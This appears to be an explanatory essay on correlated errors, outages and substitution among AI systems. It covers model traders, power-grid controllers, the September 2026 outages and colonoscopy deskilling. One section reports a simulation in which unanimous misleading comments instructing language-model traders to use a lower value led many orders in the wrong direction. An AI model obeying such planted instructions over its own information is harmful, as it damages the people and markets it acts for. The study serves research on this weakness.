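Using different models cut unwanted matches from 27% to 9%, which was still more than twice the rate for people. The models' written reasoning often showed that they understood the need for an obscure answer, but they tended to choose the same obscure answers. Making their output more random also reduced matches, but not to the human level.

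Naming a colour is very different from trading shares or choosing a supplier. The models also all received the same short instructions, while real firms give their systems different data and goals, which should make the systems less alike. The experiment is better evidence that the tendency exists than of how often it would cause trouble in a market.

### Do the errors spread to people?

If people take advice from models that make the same errors, human judgement could become less varied too. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, tested this with 568 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. He asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for forecasts and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. By the variance formula, three such forecasts are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones.

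That correlation probably overstates how alike the models are. Spiro defined the error as the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Every forecaster has the same outcome subtracted, which pushes their errors in the same direction. If one forecaster always answered 40% and another always answered 60%, their errors would have a correlation of exactly 1.

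To see whether the models had influenced people, Spiro took 179 questions that were open before and after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. The human forecasts moved slightly towards the models' answers, but they were also moving towards the truth. Once he allowed for that, he could not detect any separate influence from the models.

This is weak evidence that people are immune. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and Metaculus forecasters are unusually skilled, with a better record than any of the three models. The later human forecasts were also made soon after 1 February 2023, when few people had used a chatbot for long and the models that Spiro tested did not yet exist.

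He also found that people's errors from before ChatGPT appeared resembled the models' errors. For instance, both overestimated the chances of events in technology. The comparison covers only five subject areas, so the resemblance could be a coincidence. If it is not, the models may have learned these biases from human writing, and a person who checks a model's answer could make the same mistake as the model.

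So buying from different vendors does not guarantee independent errors, although it may reduce the overlap. The imaginary insurer could measure the overlap by running two vendors' models on 1,000 old claims whose correct decisions it knows. If each model gets 100 wrong, independent errors would produce about 10 shared errors, while 64 shared errors would mean a correlation of 0.6. The insurer would learn little from this test about a new kind of fraud that does not appear among the old claims.

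## Substitution and adaptation as ways to loosen coupling

A second model that makes the same mistakes as the first is a poor check on it, but it can still take over when the first one fails. In Perrow's account, a tightly coupled system has only the substitutes that its designers planned. A general-purpose model can serve as a substitute that nobody planned. Suppose the program that reads scanned claim forms at the imaginary insurer stops working. The language model that the insurer already pays for to draft letters can also read the forms, though the form-reading program could not have drafted letters.

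Learned systems may also loosen coupling by adapting. A fixed procedure stops or does the wrong thing when conditions differ from what its designers expected. A system that responds to the new conditions may reach the same result another way and so keep a disturbance from spreading.

A substitute that works well tends to become the regular method. If the insurer cancels the form reader, it no longer has a substitute, and a fault in the language model will stop the processing of both letters and forms.

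### Rerouting electricity

Power grids are a good test of adaptation because their failures cascade. A line that stays overloaded for too long disconnects automatically, and its load moves to other lines, which may then overload. Suppose three parallel lines carry 80 megawatts each and can carry up to 100. If one fails, the other two must carry 120 each, and both will soon disconnect. An operator who can send 50 of the 240 megawatts by another route reduces the load on the two lines to 95 each and stops the cascade.

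The French grid operator RTE and its partners have run a series of competitions, called Learning to Run a Power Network, for software that does this on a simulated grid. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (2021) describes the 2020 contest, in which maintenance, random faults and a simulated attacker disconnected lines for hours at a time. The controllers could change how the lines connected to each other, which was cheap, or change the power stations' output, which was expensive. In the robustness track, the attacker cut one of the most heavily loaded lines at unpredictable moments, according to *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Power Network Topology Control* (2023).

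Many entrants used reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. The report on the first competition, *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019), concluded that these controllers could make decisions in real time but still fell well short of the best possible performance, especially at optimising power flows continuously. Four years later, *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Power Network Topology Control* still described the research as being at its very beginning. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (2026) uses a method inspired by AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by playing against itself.

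A controller can reroute power only if other lines have spare capacity. If the other route in the example could take only 20 megawatts, the two lines would still carry 110 each, and the controller would have to change production or cut off customers. The competition also let controllers see the complete state of the grid at every step, whereas operators in a real emergency may have missing or misleading readings, as they did at Three Mile Island. The competition is therefore better evidence that software can find other routes than that it would find them during a blackout.

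### Language models as traders

Markets have to absorb shocks too. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) simulated 100 rounds of trading in a single asset. The asset's true value jumped from 100 to 120 after about a third of the rounds and fell to 90 after about two-thirds. Some of the traders were language models, which saw recent prices and a slightly inaccurate estimate of the true value. The rest were "noise traders", which bought and sold at random. Each market used only one language model: Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or a version of Gemini 2.0 Flash.

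The price stayed closer to the true value when more of the traders were language models. When all of them were, the remaining error was about 1.3 with Gemini, 1.7 with Haiku and 2.1 with Sonnet. Gemini had the smallest error because it placed the largest orders for a given gap between price and value. Sonnet, which had the highest scores of the three on general benchmarks, traded most cautiously and left the largest error.

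The researchers then gave every language model the same eight comments in each round, all claiming that the estimate of the true value was 25–30% too high and telling the models to trade on a lower one. If the estimate was 120 and the price was 100, a model that followed the comments would put the true value at roughly 92 to 96 and sell when it should have bought. In markets with only language models, the average error rose to between five and seven times that in markets with only random traders. Every order had moved the price in the right direction when the models saw ordinary mixed commentary, but with the misleading comments only 68% of Gemini's orders, 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's did.

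Both results come from the models' ability to respond to new information. A hand-written program that traded only on the gap between price and estimate would have ignored the comments, but it would also have ignored a true warning that the estimate was wrong.

The second test was harsh because the comments were unanimous in every round and gave instructions as well as information, so it partly measured obedience. The first test was easy because random traders know nothing about the asset, and almost any informed trader would improve on them. Human traders or older trading programs would have been a more useful comparison. The first test also had only five runs of each condition, and the second had three. Each market contained a single language model, so the simulations cannot show whether different models would have corrected each other.

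In another experiment in the paper, Ross and colleagues had seven models respond to 64 market scenarios, then removed the part of each model's trading explained by the gap between price and value. They measured how closely the remainders matched in each of the 21 pairs of models. Pairs of more capable models matched more closely, while sharing a provider made no significant difference, much as Kim and colleagues found for wrong answers. The variance of the remainder was 0.021 for a single model, and the researchers estimated that averaging any number of models could not reduce it below 0.010, so about half of the variance is common to the models.

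This is a small test. Each model appears in six of the 21 pairs, so the pairs are not independent evidence. The remainder is not all error either, since a model may have good reason to follow a price trend. Three models are also too few to establish what the paper's title suggests, that more capable models do more damage in a market. But a trading firm that adds a model from a second company should not assume that the two will behave differently.

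### The outages of 3 September 2026

Claude, Grok and ChatGPT all had outages on the morning of 3 September 2026, which tested customers' plans to switch between AI companies. Times in the table are US Eastern. The table draws on the companies' status updates and statements, as reported in Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* and Tauschek's *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap*.

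| Service | Trouble began | Trouble ended | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude (Anthropic) | 9:26 | 12:16 | An infrastructure issue |
| Grok (SpaceXAI) | 9:30 | 13:07 | An outage at the company's computing centre in Memphis |
| ChatGPT and Codex (OpenAI) | 10:43 | Fix at 11:17, but more errors before OpenAI closed the incident at 12:55 | A routing error |

A firm that used Claude and kept Grok in reserve would have had trouble with both within four minutes. If it had switched to ChatGPT instead, it would have had an hour and 17 minutes before ChatGPT also began to fail. All three services had problems for at least 34 minutes, although some users still had access. Outside monitoring also showed failures at Google's Gemini between about 10:45 and 11:15, according to Tauschek, but Google listed no incident.

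Claude and Grok may have failed together because they shared a building, but nobody has confirmed a common cause. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Signs Computing Deal With SpaceX to Meet AI Demand* (2026) reported that Anthropic had agreed in May to use more than 300 megawatts of computing capacity at SpaceX's Memphis site. After the outage, SpaceXAI apologised to its "compute partners", according to Bell's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026). The four-minute interval makes a shared cause plausible, but Anthropic did not say where its own fault lay.

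The other hypothesis is that people and programs that lost Claude and Grok moved to ChatGPT in large numbers and overloaded it. Something similar may have happened in June 2024, when the AI search service Perplexity ran out of capacity after a surge of requests while ChatGPT was down (Tech Newsday, *AI meltdown*, 2024). Gemini's reported failures also fell almost entirely within ChatGPT's first period of trouble. However, OpenAI blamed a routing error, which would explain ChatGPT's trouble without any extra users. The overlap could also be chance, since outages at these companies are common. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, did note that it was unusual for all three to be down at once.

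### Keeping a model in reserve

A firm can avoid relying on an AI company's servers by using an open-weight model, which anyone with suitable hardware can download and run. Suppose the best open-weight models are about three months behind the best closed ones. If the best closed model could settle the insurer's claims in September, an open one could probably do so by December, so the lag would hardly matter during a three-hour outage.

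The larger obstacle is cost, because the insurer would need hardware that sits idle most of the time. If it rents the hardware only in an emergency, other firms may try to rent it at the same time. The insurer would also have to prepare the model for the work. Tauschek warns against treating models as interchangeable and advises firms to test a backup on their real prompts, output formats and connections to other software.

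It can be easier to reach the same model by another route than to switch to a different model. During a Claude outage in June 2026, customers who used the model through Google Cloud or Amazon were not affected, according to an Anthropic statement quoted by TechRound. In an outage, then, the same model hosted elsewhere may be a better substitute than a different model hosted in the same place. Changing hosts doesn't help when the model gives a wrong answer, because it will probably give the wrong answer again.

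### Can people take over?

A person who knows the work can substitute for a machine, but people may lose a skill they seldom use. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence of this, by Budzyń and colleagues (2025). Four Polish clinics had introduced software that points out possible growths during a colonoscopy. The study covered 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without the software, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of procedures before and 22.4% after.

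The study had no control group, so a change in the patients or the season could explain some of the drop. A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without the software, then with it, then without it again, and measured how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

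| | Before | With software | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly better or worse after the software was removed than before it was introduced. The less experienced doctors did better while they had it, but the researchers found no lasting gain after adjusting for differences between patients.

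The Norwegian trial deserves more weight because it is larger and its researchers planned it in advance, but it does not rule out a modest loss. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with anything from a 24% fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12% rise. (The Polish estimate for adenomas was a 31% fall.) The software made no measurable difference to these doctors while they were using it, so they may never have come to rely on it. Three of the seven less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase. Every doctor in both studies had first learned to work without the software, which may not be true of the next generation.

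### When a substitute helps

A substitute loosens coupling if it fails independently of the thing it replaces, has enough spare capacity and can take over in time.

Even a small shared dependence can remove most of the benefit. Suppose two providers are each down 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If they fail independently, they will be down together for about 53 minutes a year. If a tenth of each provider's downtime comes from a supplier they share, that rises to about nine and a half hours.

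Customers may not know about such suppliers. OpenAI traced an outage on 23 July 2026 to a failure during network maintenance at an outside infrastructure provider. The provider's automatic defences against attack then caused a second wave of disruption. Tauschek describes a June 2025 fault at Google Cloud that also disabled several services at Cloudflare, a separate company, because a Cloudflare product relied on outside storage that failed in the same incident. A firm that used one of these companies as a backup for the other could have lost both.

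Capacity is a problem when many customers need the same substitute at once. If three equal providers each run at 75% of capacity and one fails, the other two each face demand equal to 112.5% of their capacity and may fail as well. To cover for one failure, all three would have to stay below two-thirds of capacity. Programs that repeat a request whenever they get no answer add to the load. Spare capacity is expensive, and an AI company has little reason to pay for computers that would mainly serve its rivals' customers during an outage.

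How quickly a substitute must take over depends on the work. If the insurer receives 1,000 claims over an eight-hour day, about 375 arrive during a three-hour outage. Four practised clerks could settle 75 of them, and the other 300 could wait until the model is running again. If the model were out of service for a month, the same clerks would fall behind by 800 claims a day. An AI agent that stops halfway through a long task is harder to replace, because it may have changed some records and not others, and its substitute has to find out which ones it changed. If the insurer has promised to pay customers within minutes, a backup that takes an hour to start will be too late.
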